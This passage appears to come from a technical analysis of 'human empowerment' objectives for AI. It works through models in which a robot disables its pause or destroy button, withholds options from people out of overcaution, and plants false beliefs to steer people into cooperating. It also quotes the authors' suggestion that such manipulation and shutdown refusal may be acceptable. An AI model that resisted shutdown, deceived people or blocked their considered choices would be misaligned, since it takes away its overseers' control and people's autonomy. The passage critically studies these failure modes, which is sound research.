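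While the robot waits to carry out an order, the person can still choose, but once it acts they can't. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect a patient robot to ask for more confirmations than an impatient one. They argue that it will eventually obey, since a person whose orders never take effect has no power, but they don't calculate how long it would delay. A designer who raises γ_r to protect long-run options should check that the robot doesn't also become slow to carry out people's decisions.

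### Pause and destroy buttons

How the robot treats its own off switch depends more directly on γ_r. In the 2025 example, a person can attain 100 goals while the robot is running and a smaller number, x, without its help. The robot decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work, and each working button gives the person one more attainable goal. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step, and to destroy it with probability q.

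With γ_r = 0.99, η = 1 and both probabilities at 1%, the robot never leaves the destroy button working, and it leaves the pause button working only if x is at least about 49. Heitzig and Potham put this threshold at about 1, but their formula omits the chance that the person destroys the robot while it is running. Solving the model they describe gives 49. At that threshold, any robot that slightly more than doubles the number of goals a person can achieve would disable its pause button, whereas at a threshold of 1 only a robot that people could hardly manage without would do so.

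When the chance of destruction is 0.1%, the robot leaves both buttons working if x is at least 92. A more patient robot tolerates much less risk of destruction. At x = 92, it tolerates up to about 0.1% per step when γ_r is 0.99, and 0.01% when γ_r is 0.999. The threshold for pausing hardly changes with patience, because a pause is temporary.

The 2026 paper restates the example with power in bits, but the formula in its proof fits numbers of goals. Its published result, that the robot allows pausing when p is below about one in eleven, is therefore for a person with 100 goals with the robot and 90 without. If the figures really were in bits, with η = 1 and a pause button worth one bit, the condition would be

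$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma_r\,(2^d-1)}$$

where d is the number of bits the robot's help adds. A robot that adds 1 bit would always allow pausing. One that adds 3 bits would allow it if p were below 14%, and one that adds 10 bits only if p were below 0.1%. The more useful the robot is, the less willing it is to be switched off.

In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it learns something about what the person wants from their decision. The robot here treats p and q as fixed risks, like the chance of a power cut. It therefore learns nothing when the person presses the button, and ignores the possibility that they pressed it because the robot is doing harm.

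### A pill that causes permanent coma

The same calculation determines how the robot treats people's power to harm themselves. For example, a person can attain 100 goals, and the robot can give them a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds at most one attainable goal, but taking it would permanently leave the person with only one, staying alive.

With γ_r = 0.99 and η = 1, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. A longer horizon lowers this limit, from about eleven in a million at γ_r = 0.9 to one in ten million at 0.999. At γ_r = 0.99, raising η from 1 to 2 lowers the limit to about two in a hundred million, while a plain sum of bits would allow about 22 in a million.

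This caution is sensible for a pill that someone might take by mistake, but the robot treats a considered decision the same way. It offers the option only to people who will almost certainly never use it. Earlier assistants had the same fault with any deliberate and permanent commitment. A longer horizon and a larger η both make this fault worse. The 2026 paper adds that the robot would be even more reluctant to give someone the means to harm others, because it is averse to unequal power.

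### False beliefs and long lists of goals

The robot may also deceive people if doing so gives them more power by its measure. In the 2025 example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If only one cooperates, that person attains their goal a third of the time and the other always does. If both cooperate, each succeeds three quarters of the time. The robot can make each believe the other will refuse. Refusing too would then be worse for them, so both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and the other exponents at 1, disempowerment falls from 10, when only one cooperates, to about 3.6.

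This example ends after one choice, so it leaves out what happens when people discover that the robot misled them. A far-sighted robot might expect that discovery to reduce people's power later, which would give it a reason to be honest but also a reason to prevent the discovery. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

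They list manipulation and refusing shutdown among the possible effects of their objective, but say it isn't clear that these are undesirable, since the robot would do them only when they increase human power as measured. That defence assumes the measure is right, which is in doubt. They also call for independent attempts to break the approach, and warn that flaws in training could give the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world.

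Another risk is that people become dependent on the robot. A robot that expects to run forever has little reason to teach people to manage without it. The proposed remedy is to have the robot assume a probability of breaking down at each step that is greater than 1 − γ_r. With a horizon of 100 steps, that probability is above 1% per step. This risk is not part of the discount factor, so it does not reduce the weight the robot gives to people's options after a breakdown.

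Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot can game the choice of the list of possible goals, and they do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself. Even without gaming, the list can distort the horizon. Suppose it contains 1,000 things a person can do today and 10 that take decades. Even with almost no discounting, permanently losing all 10 reduces the person's power by about 0.014 bits. If someone described the slow goals in enough detail to turn them into 1,000 goals, losing them would reduce it by a full bit. Setting γ_h carefully therefore achieves little if the list contains few long-term goals. The 2026 paper offers an alternative that needs no separate list because it treats every possible future state as a goal, but the number of goals then depends on how detailed the model is.

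### What the experiments tested

The 2025 paper contains the only experiment with a robot that plans over many steps. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot received no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham set both discount factors to 0.99 and η to 1.1, and did not report results for other values. The robot's task was to open up new options, not to weigh a brief gain against a permanent loss, so a much more short-sighted robot might have done equally well.

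Long horizons would also be harder to compute. If the robot looks only H steps ahead, the paper's upper limit on the resulting error is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma_r^H}{(1-\gamma_r)^3}$$

Ignoring the other constants, reducing this worst-case error limit to 1 takes about 1,400 steps at γ_r = 0.99 and about 21,000 at 0.999. The real error may be far smaller, but the limit is still a reason to test the longer horizon directly.

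The 2026 paper has no experiments with a trained robot. It leaves them to a companion paper on larger environments, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The November paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues includes simulations covering 50,000 random states with five possible goals each. These simulations last only one step, so neither discount factor affects them.
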